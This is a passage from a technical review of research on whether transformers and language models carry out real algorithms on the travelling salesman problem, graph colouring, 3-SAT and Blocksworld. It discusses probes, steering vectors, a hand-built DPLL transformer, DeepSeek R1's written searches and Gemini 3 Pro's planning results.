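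For each feature, they overlaid ten maps in one plot and coloured every city by the feature's activation. Boundary features respond to cities on the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band stretched around all the cities would form. Cluster features respond to cities in dense areas, and separator features to cities along straight or curved lines that divide the map. All of this information could help build a tour. For example, the shortest tour on a flat map always visits the cities on the hull in their order around the hull.

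Narad and colleagues call their analysis "primarily correlational", and they did not remove, add or patch any feature. The study therefore doesn't show that the decoder reads these features, that they affect its choice of the next city or that they make tours shorter. The encoder also finishes before the decoder picks the first city, so a feature found in the encoder can describe the map but can't show how the solver chooses a route through it.

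Even the labels given to the features may be wrong. When cities are spread evenly over a square, those on the convex hull nearly always lie close to the square's sides, so a feature that responds only to coordinates near the sides would look like a hull detector in the plots. Moving all the cities into a small area in the middle of the square would distinguish the two explanations. A solver with random weights would be another useful control.

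### Probes and interventions on other solvers

Avoiding the mistake at C in the five-city example takes more information than which city is closest. In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in three transformer solvers, AM, POMO and LEHD. AM has the design that Narad and colleagues adopted. They used linear probes to distinguish roads in the shortest tour from roads that a greedy rule would favour but the shortest tour doesn't use. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random road of the first kind above a random road of the second, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.49 on AM's initial vectors. After the networks had processed the map, it was 0.76 for AM and POMO and 0.86 for LEHD.

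Distance alone doesn't explain these scores. When Zhang and colleagues let the probe use products of vector entries, it predicted distances fairly well from AM's initial vectors but still scored only 0.52 at recognising the right roads. The solvers must therefore compute something else that helps identify those roads, although the probes don't show that the solvers use it to choose roads.

In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) examined the same three solvers by observing their tours and changing their activations. They divided each map into nested layers by repeatedly removing the cities on the hull. AM tends to sweep anti-clockwise around its starting city and POMO clockwise, and both keep moving between the outer and inner layers. A boundary feature could help produce such a sweep, because the outermost layer is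 the hull, but nobody has tested this.

The sweep works reasonably well on evenly spread cities like those in training, but on clustered maps it causes unnecessary jumps between clusters. When Askari and colleagues retrained POMO on clustered maps, it moved between the layers inside one cluster before going on to the next, and its tours improved on every type of map they tested. We would expect a learned heuristic to depend on its training maps in this way.

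Their main intervention was on LEHD, whose large decoder processes the remaining cities again at every step. They took LEHD's second choice for the next city and let the model continue from there to see which cities followed. They then returned to the original position and strengthened the representations of the cities two to five steps along this route, without changing those of the two candidates for the next step. As controls, they used random directions and other future steps. LEHD's preference between the two candidates shifted, and they conclude that its representations of later cities influence its immediate choice.

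Looking a few cities ahead can avoid mistakes like the one at C, but it can't guarantee the shortest tour. The experiment also doesn't validate the features Narad and colleagues found, which come from a different network and describe the map instead of a planned route.

### Reusable steps in language models

A language model can solve the travelling salesman problem in writing, by proposing tours and adding up their lengths. Lippl and colleagues looked for what they call algorithmic primitives, minimal operations such as finding the nearest city or computing a distance. They studied Microsoft's language model Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a reasoning model built from it. The tasks were the travelling salesman problem, 3-SAT, questions from the AIME mathematics competition, and finding the shortest path between two points in a tree.

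They recorded Phi-4's residual stream at layer 17 for every token of the written reasoning and sorted the vectors into 50 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest average. They then read each cluster's tokens in context and named the cluster after the step those tokens had in common. One cluster was active where the text identified the closest city or a nearest-neighbour tour, so they called it "nearest neighbor". GPT-4o labelled the same cluster "Selecting best path based on edge weights", which also fits many other methods.

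To turn a cluster into a vector they could inject, the researchers averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads over all its tokens. They had chosen these heads for their influence on simple tasks such as naming antonyms and capitals. While Phi-4 wrote its answer, they added the vector v to its residual stream h at one layer, with an adjustable strength α:

h(new) = h + α · v

The table shows each vector's largest effect on the behaviour it should produce. To test whether a vector merely makes certain words more likely, the researchers also built a substitute from the 100 tokens whose likelihood it raises most.

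| Vector | Behaviour measured | Change with the vector | Change with the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of nearest-neighbour tours | +56% | +21% |
| Generate path | Number of different tours | +144% | +62% |
| Compute distance | Tokens before the first distance sum | −87% | −72% |
| Final answer | Tokens before the final answer | −82% | −16% |
| Compare or verify 2 | Words about verification | +707% | +72% |
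| Compare or verify | Words about comparison | +1,104% | +2,459% |

These are the best results across six layers and many injection strengths, so they overstate the effect of a typical injection. The last row is the weakest evidence, because the substitute had an even larger effect than the original vector. At the setting that most increased Phi-4's use of words about comparison, the number of new tours it proposed also fell by 96 per cent. The evidence for the nearest-neighbour vector is more convincing, because that vector had a larger effect than its substitute. At its best setting it hardly changed the number of tours, so it mainly affected which tours the model proposed. None of the six measures shows whether the model's final tour became shorter.

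Lippl and colleagues injected vectors only on the travelling salesman problem and some small path tasks. On the travelling salesman problem, vectors from AIME reasoning made Phi-4 propose more tours, and a higher share of them were nearest-neighbour tours. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers added a vector for naming the last point of a path to one for choosing the point with the higher reward. Injecting the sum let the model choose the better of two end points without examples, about as accurately as it otherwise did with several examples. The effect was weaker in both Phi-4 models. On 3-SAT and the tree task, the researchers only clustered and compared the reasoning.

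### Base and reasoning-tuned models

On the travelling salesman problem, Phi-4 either worked through a brute-force search or guessed a tour and didn't try to improve it. Phi-4-Reasoning tended to start with the nearest-neighbour tour from city 0 and then edit it, and it compared and verified its tours more often than Phi-4 did. On 3-SAT, Phi-4-Reasoning was more likely to explore what follows if a particular clause is true, while Phi-4 more often set individual variables to true or false. On the tree task, Phi-4 used explicit breadth-first search more often than Phi-4-Reasoning.

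The researchers clustered activations taken only from Phi-4, even for text that Phi-4-Reasoning had written. The comparison therefore shows how the models' written methods differ, but not whether their internal mechanisms do.

Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy is evidence that it starts with the nearest-neighbour tour from city 0 and tries a limited number of changes. The model did better when that tour was close to the shortest one, even after the researchers controlled for the number of cities. A complete search would succeed wherever it began. Correct answers alone don't show which method the model used. For example, on the full six-city prompt behind the earlier example, the nearest-neighbour tour from city 0 has the minimum length of 195, so a brute-force search through all 60 tours would find the same length.

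Shared primitives alone do not make an algorithm, because different methods can use the same ones. Brute-force search generates tours, adds up their lengths and compares each with the best so far, but so does a method that only makes a few changes to a nearest-neighbour tour. Brute force guarantees the shortest tour because it checks every one. The guarantee therefore depends on which tours the model generates and when it stops, and the experiments did not identify a vector that controls these decisions correctly on every map.

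Lippl and colleagues found that the models repeatedly cycled through clusters such as those for generating paths and computing distances, but both methods would produce such cycles. They acknowledge that their primitives don't always correspond to a known algorithm, and that the models may draw on similar examples from training. The same operation could appear in several tasks because the model has memorised a way of writing solutions. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the evidence fits a learned heuristic with checks better than an exact search.

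### A randomised strategy for colouring rings

In graph colouring, connected points must receive different colours. Deciding whether three colours are enough for an arbitrary graph is NP-complete, but von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied only rings of ten points in *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*. They call the problem itself trivial, since anyone who sees the whole ring can alternate two colours.

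They made it harder by limiting communication. Each point starts with only its own number, from 1 to 10, and attends only to its two neighbours. The transformer has two layers, so information can travel only two steps, and each point must choose a colour using at most five of the ten numbers. A fixed rule may work for many orders of the numbers around the ring but fail for others. The network therefore also receives a random input, called a seed, which lets it colour the same ring differently on different runs.

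Ordinary training gives the network little reason to use the seed. Suppose a fixed rule always succeeds on one ring and always fails on another, while a randomised rule fails 60 per cent of the time on both. The fixed rule has the lower average failure rate, 0.5 instead of 0.6. Von Oswald and colleagues changed the objective to

loss = (average over rings of (average loss over seeds)^q)^(1/q)

With q = 1, this is the ordinary average. With q = 10, the fixed rule in the example scores 0.93 and the randomised one still scores 0.6, so training now favours randomisation. As q increases, the worst ring dominates the loss, as if an adversary who knew the network's strategy but not its seed had chosen the ring. The colouring experiment approximated this adversary through the value of q rather than by searching for the worst ring.

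With q = 1, the trained network ignored the seed, so it got each ring either always right or always wrong. With larger values of q, its success varied with the seed, and it did much better on difficult rings than a network with a fixed seed. A majority vote over several seeds brought its success rate close to 100 per cent. Voting works if a correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one, in which case more runs make the correct answer more likely to win.

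A colouring is also easy to check, so a program could run the network repeatedly until it produced a valid one. If each run succeeded independently with probability 0.4, the chance of at least one success in ten runs would be 1 − 0.6^10, or about 99.4 per cent. Repetition would not help a network that ignores its seed, because it would make the same mistake every time. Ren and Liu's relabelled Sudoku puzzles helped their model in a similar way, by giving it different routes to the same solution.

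Success on the rings is weak evidence against memorisation. There are only 181,440 different rings of ten numbered points, and training used about 77 million examples, so the network probably saw every ring hundreds of times. The network cannot recognise a whole ring at any single point, but it could still have learned which colours suit particular local patterns. The researchers showed that its output depends on the seed, but did not identify the rule that turns the seed into colours. The network's input format also covers only ten points, so it has not learned a general algorithm for rings of every size.

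Repeated runs also help with the travelling salesman problem, though less decisively. Bresson and Laurent report a gap of 4.53 per cent for AM on 100-city maps when it builds one tour, 2.26 per cent with 1,280 sampled tours and 2.18 per cent with 5,000. The shortest tour in a sample is easy to find, but there is no comparably quick way to check whether it is the shortest possible.

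## Random 3-SAT: reasoning models that search in writing

3-SAT has no equivalent of a slightly long tour, because an assignment either satisfies the formula or it doesn't. To show that a formula is unsatisfiable, a solver has to rule out every assignment, which a learned heuristic cannot do. Backtracking search can, but it takes too many dependent steps for a single forward pass, so a language model would have to write it out in a chain of thought. Researchers have built a transformer that carries out this search exactly and trained others to imitate it. They have also found what looks like backtracking search in the text of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025.

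### DPLL as a written text

DPLL guesses values for variables and follows their consequences by unit propagation. When every literal in a clause is false, DPLL backtracks to the most recent guess and flips it. The flipped value no longer counts as a guess, because the search has ruled out the alternative. If every literal in a clause is false and no guesses remain, the formula is unsatisfiable.

Pan and colleagues use an example with four variables:

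(not A or not B or not D) and (not A or C or D) and (not A or not B or not C) and (A or not B or not D) and (A or B or not D) and (A or not B or D)

| Step | Move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B true | Guess |
| 2 | A true | Guess |
| 3 | D false | Required by (not A or not B or not D) |
| 4 | C true | Required by (not A or C or D) |
| 5 | Backtrack | (not A or not B or not C) has no literal left |
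| 6 | A false | Opposite of the last guess |
| 7 | D false | Required by (A or not B or not D) |
| 8 | Backtrack | (A or not B or D) has no literal left |
| 9 | B false | Opposite of the last remaining guess |
| 10 | C true | Guess |
| 11 | D true | Guess |
| 12 | A true | Required by (A or B or not D) |

Every clause now contains a true literal, so the formula is satisfiable. If DPLL had started with B false, it would never have met a contradiction. The guesses affect how long the search takes, but not the verdict.

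A model can write the same search as a short text, with one line for each attempt:

guess B, guess A, not D, C, backtrack

guess B, not A, not D, backtrack

not B, guess C, guess D, A, satisfiable

After each "backtrack", the text repeats the values that still hold, so the network only has to read back to the last "backtrack" to find the current assignment. Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku transformer had a harder task, because abandoned placements stayed in its text among the valid ones.

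### A transformer built to run DPLL

The transformer that Pan and colleagues constructed to carry out this procedure relies on dot products between vectors with one entry for each literal, so p variables need 2p entries. One vector, T, marks the literals that are true, and another, N, marks those that are not yet false. If the vector c marks the literals of a clause, two dot products provide all the information that DPLL needs:

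- If c · T is at least 1 for every clause, the assignment satisfies the formula.
- If c · N is 0 for any clause, the search has reached a contradiction.
- If c · N is 1, the clause has one possible literal left, which must be true.

After step 3 in the example, A and B are true and D is false. The clause (not A or C or D) requires C to be true, but (not A or not B or not C) requires it to be false. The network writes one of these values, and the next forward pass detects the contradiction.

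To check whether the assignment is a solution, one attention head gives each clause the score −c · T and an extra reference position the score −0.5. A clause without a true literal scores 0 and attracts the attention. If every clause has a true literal, they all score −1 or less, and the attention goes to the reference position. The head distinguishes the two cases in a single step, regardless of the number of clauses. The other tests work similarly but use N in place of T, and the test for forced literals uses a reference score of −1.5.

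The network then picks its next token by the first rule that applies:

1. If the assignment satisfies the formula, write "satisfiable".
2. If there is a contradiction and no guess remains, write "unsatisfiable".
3. If there is a contradiction and a guess remains, write "backtrack".
4. After "backtrack", copy the previous attempt as far as its last guess, then write the opposite of that guess.
5. If a clause requires a literal, write that literal.
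6. Otherwise, write "guess" and then any variable without a value.

To enforce this order, the output layer gives higher logits to the tokens of earlier rules.

The network's size limit has several causes. Each additional variable needs its own tokens and two more vector entries. The weights also have to distinguish all the positions in the text, and the longest possible search grows exponentially with the number of variables. Finally, real attention always gives some weight to lower-scoring positions. Pan and colleagues multiplied the scores by a constant to reduce that weight. When the constant was too small, the network made more mistakes on formulas with more variables. With a large enough constant, it gave the right verdict on every formula in their 51 test sets, which contained 2,000 formulas each and covered 4 to 20 variables.

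### Models trained on written searches

To test whether training can produce such a procedure, Pan and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with about 70 million and 160 million parameters on searches in this format. They trained some models only on formulas with 6 to 10 variables and others only on formulas with 11 to 15.

The formulas came from three distributions. Each "paired" formula has a partner that differs in only one literal but has the opposite verdict. "Random" formulas have no such partner, and in "skewed" formulas certain variables and signs appear more often than others. The table gives the results for 11 to 15 variables. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of correct verdicts and the second is the percentage of texts in which every step followed the rules of DPLL.

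| Trained on | Tested on paired | Tested on random | Tested on skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 99.8 / 98.7 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 99.4 / 97.0 |
| Random | 99.9 / 97.6 | 99.8 / 98.0 | 99.7 / 96.0 |
| Skewed | 99.8 / 86.1 | 99.6 / 91.7 | 99.5 / 91.5 |

The verdicts hardly depended on the training distribution, so the models had not merely learned the statistics of one kind of formula. The written steps were less reliable. When the model trained on skewed formulas was tested on paired ones, about 14 per cent of its answers had a correct verdict but at least one invalid step. Such a step can be harmless. For example, a model may wrongly write that a clause requires a variable to have a certain value, and still find a solution in which the variable has that value.

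The models did far worse on formulas with more variables than those in training. Unfamiliar tokens cannot explain this, because Pan and colleagues shuffled the variable names so that every model saw the tokens for all 20 variables. The models also had enough room for the text. A formula with 20 variables takes up to 352 tokens, and the hand-built network never needed more than about 485 for its search, so together they fit within the trained models' limit of 850. But the longer texts extended to positions that the models had rarely or never seen in training. The models may have learned the right rules but failed to find the relevant tokens at those distances, or they may have learned rules that work only for the sizes they saw. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities, because they measured only what the models wrote.

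### Accuracy across the hard region

General-purpose language models don't receive training of this kind, at least not in any known quantity. Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, gave about 6,000 formulas to GPT-4 Turbo and several weaker models. When GPT-4 Turbo had to supply a satisfying assignment or state that none existed, its accuracy fell to about 10 per cent in the hard region and recovered at higher ratios of clauses to variables, while the other models' accuracy did not recover. The researchers concluded that language models were incapable of true reasoning.

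A year later, Hazra and colleagues revised this view for one model, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They tested it alongside GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 on about 5,000 formulas with at most 10 variables and 110 clauses. In the hard region, the accuracy of the other four models again fell to about 10 per cent. R1 also did worse there than elsewhere, but it was still more accurate there than the other models were in the easy regions.

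A score of 10 per cent is surprisingly low, because a program that always answered "no solution" would be right half the time at the ratio where half of the formulas have no solution. The weaker models must therefore often have proposed assignments that violate a clause. At high ratios, "no solution" is nearly always correct, and Hazra and colleagues suspect that the models associate long inputs with this answer. Some outputs declared a formula unsatisfiable simply because it was complex.

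The number of solutions affected the models differently. Hazra and colleagues measured it as a share of all assignments:

satisfiability ratio = number of satisfying assignments / 2^n

This ratio is the probability that a random assignment satisfies the formula. The weaker models were more accurate when the ratio was high, as we would expect if they proposed a plausible assignment without searching. R1's accuracy hardly depended on the ratio, which Hazra and colleagues compare to the behaviour of a classical solver.

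However, formulas with many solutions also tend to be short. The expected ratio of solutions to possible assignments for a random formula with m clauses is (7/8)^m, or about 0.51 for 5 clauses and 0.003 for 43. The weaker models may therefore have struggled with longer formulas as well as with rarer solutions. Comparing formulas of the same length but with different numbers of solutions would separate the two effects.

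### The search in R1's text

Hazra and colleagues also compared the models' written reasoning with known search algorithms. R1 guessed values for variables, worked out the consequences, and returned to earlier guesses after contradictions. Sometimes it went back several guesses at once, to the one that caused the contradiction. It also used rules of thumb from conventional solvers, such as choosing variables that occur often in the shortest clauses, or looking for variables that are always negated or never negated.

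GPT-4o worked very differently on the same formula. It went through the clauses in order and assigned values to variables as needed. When it reached a clause that its earlier choices had made false, it declared the formula unsatisfiable without changing any of those choices.

R1 also called this formula unsatisfiable, although it has a solution. The formula's ten variables are numbered 1 to 10. R1 made variable 6 true and found that variable 1 would then have to be both true and false, so it went back and made 6 false. It should also have cleared variable 3, which it had set only after 6, but it still treated 3 as true. It then used 3 and 7 being true to conclude from the clause (not 2 or not 3 or not 7) that 2 had to be false.

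This conclusion is correct, but not for the reason R1 gave. The formula also contains (3 or not 2 or not 7), so if 2 were true, one clause would require 3 to be true and the other would require it to be false. R1 made a similar mistake later, when it wrote that a clause required a value even though another literal had already made the clause true. In the end it wrote that every path it tried seemed to lead to a contradiction, and gave its verdict with part of the search tree unexplored.

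In other texts, R1 overlooked a clause, for example by considering only 47 out of 48. R1 can therefore accept an assignment that isn't a solution if it skips a clause, or miss a solution if it stops searching early. When the researchers presented formulas as menu puzzles about guests and dishes, its search was less orderly.

These examples show the kinds of steps R1 wrote, but the analysis was qualitative and doesn't establish how often R1 completed a valid search. R1's accuracy alone doesn't establish this either, because a model that tried a few assignments and then gave up and answered "unsatisfiable" would be right about every formula that has no solution.

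### What formulas with ten variables can show

Hazra and colleagues let R1 write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. Ten variables have 1,024 possible assignments, so R1 had about 31 tokens for each, which is almost enough to list them all. Backtracking needs far fewer tokens. On ten-variable formulas near the threshold, Pan and colleagues' hand-built transformer never wrote more than about 140. R1's success therefore doesn't show that it can sustain a long search.

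For the same reason, the number of possible assignments can't explain why the other models failed. Hazra and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the hard region partly to a combinatorial explosion, but ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments. A simpler explanation is that shortcuts stop working there. At low ratios, many reasonable assignments succeed, and at high ratios, "no solution" is usually correct. In between, a model has to examine the particular formula. A drop in accuracy there is evidence that a model relies on shortcuts, but a model without a drop could be using any reliable procedure, including trying every assignment.

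R1's texts grew longer as the ratio rose and stayed long at high ratios, whereas a solver has to work longest near the threshold, and DPLL needs fewer steps at high ratios. Formulas with a higher ratio also have more clauses to read and discuss, so the length of R1's text is not clearly better evidence. Hazra and colleagues report that R1 often tried several strategies before concluding that a formula had no solution.

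### Separating the ratio from the difficulty

On random formulas, the ratio of clauses to variables and the difficulty of the search change together. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) separated them with Tseitin formulas, which are built from graphs. Each edge is a variable, and each point requires either an odd or an even number of its edges to be true. Adding up the true edges at every point counts each true edge twice, so the total must be even. If an odd number of points require an odd count, the total would have to be odd, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

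This argument is short, but a solver that works only with clauses may need a very long proof. Proof length grows exponentially with the size of the graph for expanders, which are highly connected graphs, but only polynomially for ladders. The formulas for both kinds of graph have about 2.67 clauses per variable. Verma measured their difficulty with Glucose, a solver that extends DPLL by learning a new clause from each contradiction. At about 60 variables, the median number of contradictions was 5,550 for expanders and 117 for ladders.

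Verma then gave smaller formulas of both kinds to three language models, along with random formulas as controls. The models only had to say whether each formula was satisfiable, and missing answers counted as wrong.

| Formulas | Correct verdict | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ratio about 3 | Satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Expander | Unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |
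| Ladder | Unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, ratio about 6 | Unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |

Two of the three models did better on ladders than on expanders, as all three should if they found the same formulas hard as the solver Glucose did. Llama 4 did much worse on ladders. The random formulas with a ratio of 6 were the easiest unsatisfiable formulas for Glucose, but two of the models almost never got them right.

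The low scores make it hard to compare the models' methods with a solver's. On random formulas, Llama 4 classified all the satisfiable ones correctly and all the unsatisfiable ones incorrectly, so it was not distinguishing between them. Differences between the other two families may likewise reflect how often a formula's appearance prompts the answer "unsatisfiable". Verma found a clear example of this with formulas that describe placing pigeons in too few holes. Llama 3.3 recognised all five formulas tested as unsatisfiable in their standard form, but its accuracy fell to about 7 per cent when Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, changes that do not affect the logic.

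These three models are not reasoning models, but Verma also measured how much one reasoning model wrote. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, it used more tokens on the ladder formulas than on the harder expander formulas. The difference disappeared when Verma doubled the limit. On the random formulas with a ratio of 6, the model reached the 16,000-token limit in all 28 cases included in the analysis. As with R1, the amount of text did not track a solver's effort. This counts against the idea that the model closely imitates that solver, but the model could still be doing a less efficient search.

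### Larger formulas and newer reasoning models

Larger formulas have too many assignments to list. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models, including OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5, on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas of different sizes. They found that the models had very limited ability to solve them, especially above 25 variables, where there are more than 33 million assignments. Many models called nearly every formula satisfiable. GPT-5 did well on small formulas, but it also did worse as they grew. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so later models may do better.

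In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the models 75-variable formulas, 320 at each of five clause-to-variable ratios, and asked them to solve each one step by step and report how many guesses and backtracks they had made. A conventional solver's median number of guesses peaked near the threshold. The models' reported counts mostly stayed low or fluctuated. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose markedly, and the share of formulas it judged satisfiable did not follow the true share.

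Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the numbers don't come from an internal backtracking process. But the numbers are poor evidence either way about whether a model searched. The prompt asked for a final answer without explanation, so a reasoning model might search in its chain of thought and then miscount or invent the total. If researchers can read the chain of thought, counting the guesses and backtracks in it would be more informative.

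The verdicts need a better test too, because a model that always answers "satisfiable" can score highly on a set with few unsatisfiable formulas. Zhang and colleagues therefore created pairs of minimally different formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model judged both correctly. They call this score the accurate differentiation rate. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets half of the individual formulas right but scores 0 on the pairs, and random guessing scores 25 per cent. Models with higher scores also tended to supply assignments that satisfied the formulas.

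Reasoning models including GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model scored very high on 2-SAT, even with more than 50 variables. Formulas of that size have over 10^15 possible assignments, so the models cannot have tried them all. Hazra and colleagues also found that R1 was almost perfect on smaller 2-SAT formulas, and on Horn-SAT, a restricted version of satisfiability that propagation alone can solve.

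The contrast with 3-SAT may come from how much backtracking each problem requires. In 2-SAT, once one literal in a clause is false, the other must be true. If a guess and all its consequences cause no contradiction, the remaining clauses contain none of the variables set so far, and the solver never has to reconsider that guess. In 3-SAT, a guess can cause no immediate contradiction and still turn out to be wrong many guesses later. The reasoning models may be good at propagation but poor at keeping track of nested guesses, which would fit R1's mistake with variable 3.

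Formula length is another possible explanation. At their thresholds, a 2-SAT formula with 50 variables has about 100 literals, while a 3-SAT formula with 25 variables has about 320. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding easy clauses to the 2-SAT formulas until they are as long as the 3-SAT formulas.

### What chooses each step

Even a perfect written search would not show how the network picks its next guess. The network might count how often each variable occurs, copy a habit from worked examples in its training data, or use partial information about the solution that it has already computed. The choice doesn't affect the correctness of the search, because DPLL gives the right verdict whichever variable it guesses, provided that it draws only valid conclusions and leaves no branch unexplored. A network could therefore follow a general algorithm in its text and choose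 its guesses by a learned heuristic. R1's documented failures were in the steps that DPLL prescribes, rather than in the choice of variable.

The written steps might also be valid but have little effect on the verdict. Hazra and colleagues found that R1 recognised satisfiable formulas accurately but, in the hard region, often failed to find satisfying assignments. A successful search would have produced an assignment, so the correct verdicts cannot all have come from successful searches. Experiments that alter the text are needed to test whether the written steps cause the answer.

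Researchers also have to examine the activations to find out what determines each written step. Lippl and colleagues clustered Phi-4's activations on written 3-SAT reasoning, but they did not intervene on them in that task. R1's mistake suggests a more specific experiment for models with public weights. After the model backtracks, a probe could test whether its residual stream still represents a cleared variable as true. If it does, researchers could patch in the representation of an unassigned variable and see whether the next written step becomes valid. A valid step would show that the model uses an internal record of the assignment when it writes its search.

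## Blocksworld planning: success on instances that break into parts

GPT-5 and other reasoning models become less accurate as 3-SAT formulas grow beyond a few dozen variables. Finding the shortest plan in Blocksworld is also NP-hard, yet Google's reasoning model Gemini 3 Pro has written a valid Blocksworld plan of 1,122 actions. The instances in that test had a special structure that lets a simple rule solve them without any search, so this plan does not show that the model can search a huge space of possibilities.

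### Deadlocks make shortest plans hard to find

A Blocksworld instance consists of a table, some blocks stacked in towers, and a goal such as "B is on A". A hand can hold one block at a time and can only take a block with nothing on top of it. It can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack one from another block, or stack one on another block. Moving a block therefore takes two actions.

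Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, even when the goal specifies the position of every block. Finding any valid plan is easy. We can put all the blocks on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, which moves each block at most twice. Gupta and Nau also describe a quick procedure whose plans are never more than twice as long as necessary. At each step it uses the first of these rules that applies:

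1. If a block can go straight to its final place on another block, move it there.
2. If a misplaced block doesn't need to be on any other block, move it to the table.
3. Otherwise, move any misplaced block that has nothing on top of it to the table.

The first two rules never waste a move. The third is for deadlocks, in which blocks obstruct each other. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Each block is where the other has to go, so one of them has to move to the table first, and the shortest plan has three moves instead of two.

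When deadlocks overlap, the hard part is choosing which blocks to put on the table. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, moving a certain block to the table resolves three deadlocks at once, more than any other first move. But every plan that makes this move has at least 16 moves, and the shortest plan has 15. Gupta and Nau show that this choice is the only source of the NP-hardness. If an instance has no deadlocks, the procedure never uses the third rule and finds a shortest plan in time that grows at most as the cube of the instance's size.

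### Digging out the targets

In April 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published tests of Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld instances, some with thousands of blocks. In most of these instances, the goal was to stack a few target blocks in a given order, and each starting tower contained at most one target. The researchers varied the height and number of towers and the number of targets.

If the depth d of a target is the number of blocks on top of it, the shortest plan for k targets has length

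C = 2(d1 + d2 + ... + dk) + 2(k − 1)

For example, suppose target A has three blocks on top of it, target B has two, and target C has none. The goal is to have C on B and B on A. Moving the three blocks above A to the table takes 6 actions, and moving the two above B takes 4. Stacking B on A takes 2 actions and stacking C on B takes 2 more, so the plan has 6 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 14 actions. The formula gives the same result, 2(3 + 2 + 0) + 2(3 − 1) = 14.

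No plan can be shorter, because B, C and each of the five blocks on top of a target have to move at least once. If these eight blocks are the only ones, they can form 394,353 arrangements, but we don't have to search through them to find the plan.

These instances contain no deadlocks, because the blocks on top of a target are not targets themselves and can go to the table and stay there. The towers are also independent, since digging out one target doesn't affect digging out another. Gupta and Nau's procedure would therefore find a shortest plan for every instance using only its first two rules.

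### Why the general planners failed

The DeepMind researchers compared Gemini with two planners, which are programs that take a formal description of any planning problem and search for a plan. LAMA looks for any valid plan, while A* with LM-Cut guarantees that any plan it finds is a shortest one. A* always extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total length, which is the number of actions so far plus an estimate of the number still needed. LM-Cut calculates that estimate and never sets it too high. Each planner had 60 seconds per instance.

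In the Grand Challenge series, which increased all the dimensions together, LAMA solved the 7 easiest of the 33 instances and A* solved none. Gemini solved 16, all with shortest plans. The smallest instance LAMA failed on had 26 towers, 6 targets and a shortest plan of 112 actions.

Independent towers are easy for a solver that treats them separately but can be very hard otherwise. Six piles of eight blocks can be cleared in about 3 × 10^33 different orders, all equally good. An optimal planner that doesn't detect this equivalence may mostly compare plans that differ only in the order of their moves.

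Large instances can also be slow to process even if they involve no difficult choices. In one instance with 12 towers of about 50 blocks each, the task was only to dig down to one block. The shortest plan had 69 actions, but LAMA didn't solve the instance within the minute. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) shows that a very restricted search finds a shortest plan for clearing any single block, in time proportional to the number of basic facts, such as "A is on B", that could hold. But 600 blocks allow 359,400 facts of this form, so a general planner has a lot to process before it can make progress. Beating such a planner within 60 seconds therefore doesn't show that Gemini searched a large space.

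In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave the planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. On 45 new Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 and the planner LAMA solved 28. The time limit explains only part of Gemini's lead. Any valid plan counted, and finding one is not NP-hard. In their reasoning, the Gemini models often used the simple method of putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plans.

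### Valid plans and shortest plans

According to the DeepMind abstract, language models track the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". The appendix supports this for only some instances. The table gives the number of plans for each series in ordinary Blocksworld form.

| Series | What increases | Instances | Gemini: valid | Gemini: shortest | LAMA: valid | LAMA: shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
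| Grand Challenge | Towers, height and targets | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| High Towers | Height, with one target | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Harvest | Towers, with one target in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Towers, with two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

In the first two series, every valid plan from Gemini was also a shortest plan, which fits the abstract's claim. But over all four series, Gemini found a shortest plan for only 43 of 174 instances, or 25 per cent.

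The difference is clearest in the interleaved series, where Gemini was about as likely to find a valid plan as in the ordinary Harvest series but less likely to find a shortest one. Each starting tower in the interleaved series contains two targets, and the order of the goal tower forces the solver to switch between starting towers. Gemini found a shortest plan for 21 per cent of instances in the ordinary series and 10 per cent in the interleaved one. Its rate of valid plans changed little on either set of figures in the study. The study puts that rate near 58 per cent, but the appendix counts give 33 per cent for Harvest and 36 per cent for the interleaved version.

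LAMA found as many shortest plans as Gemini in the interleaved series. Its plans were the shortest possible with 8 towers (84 actions, against Gemini's 110) and with 10 towers (106 against 132), although the researchers write that LAMA's plans were consistently less efficient. Gemini's plans were shorter from 12 towers onwards, and it also solved eight instances that were too large for LAMA.

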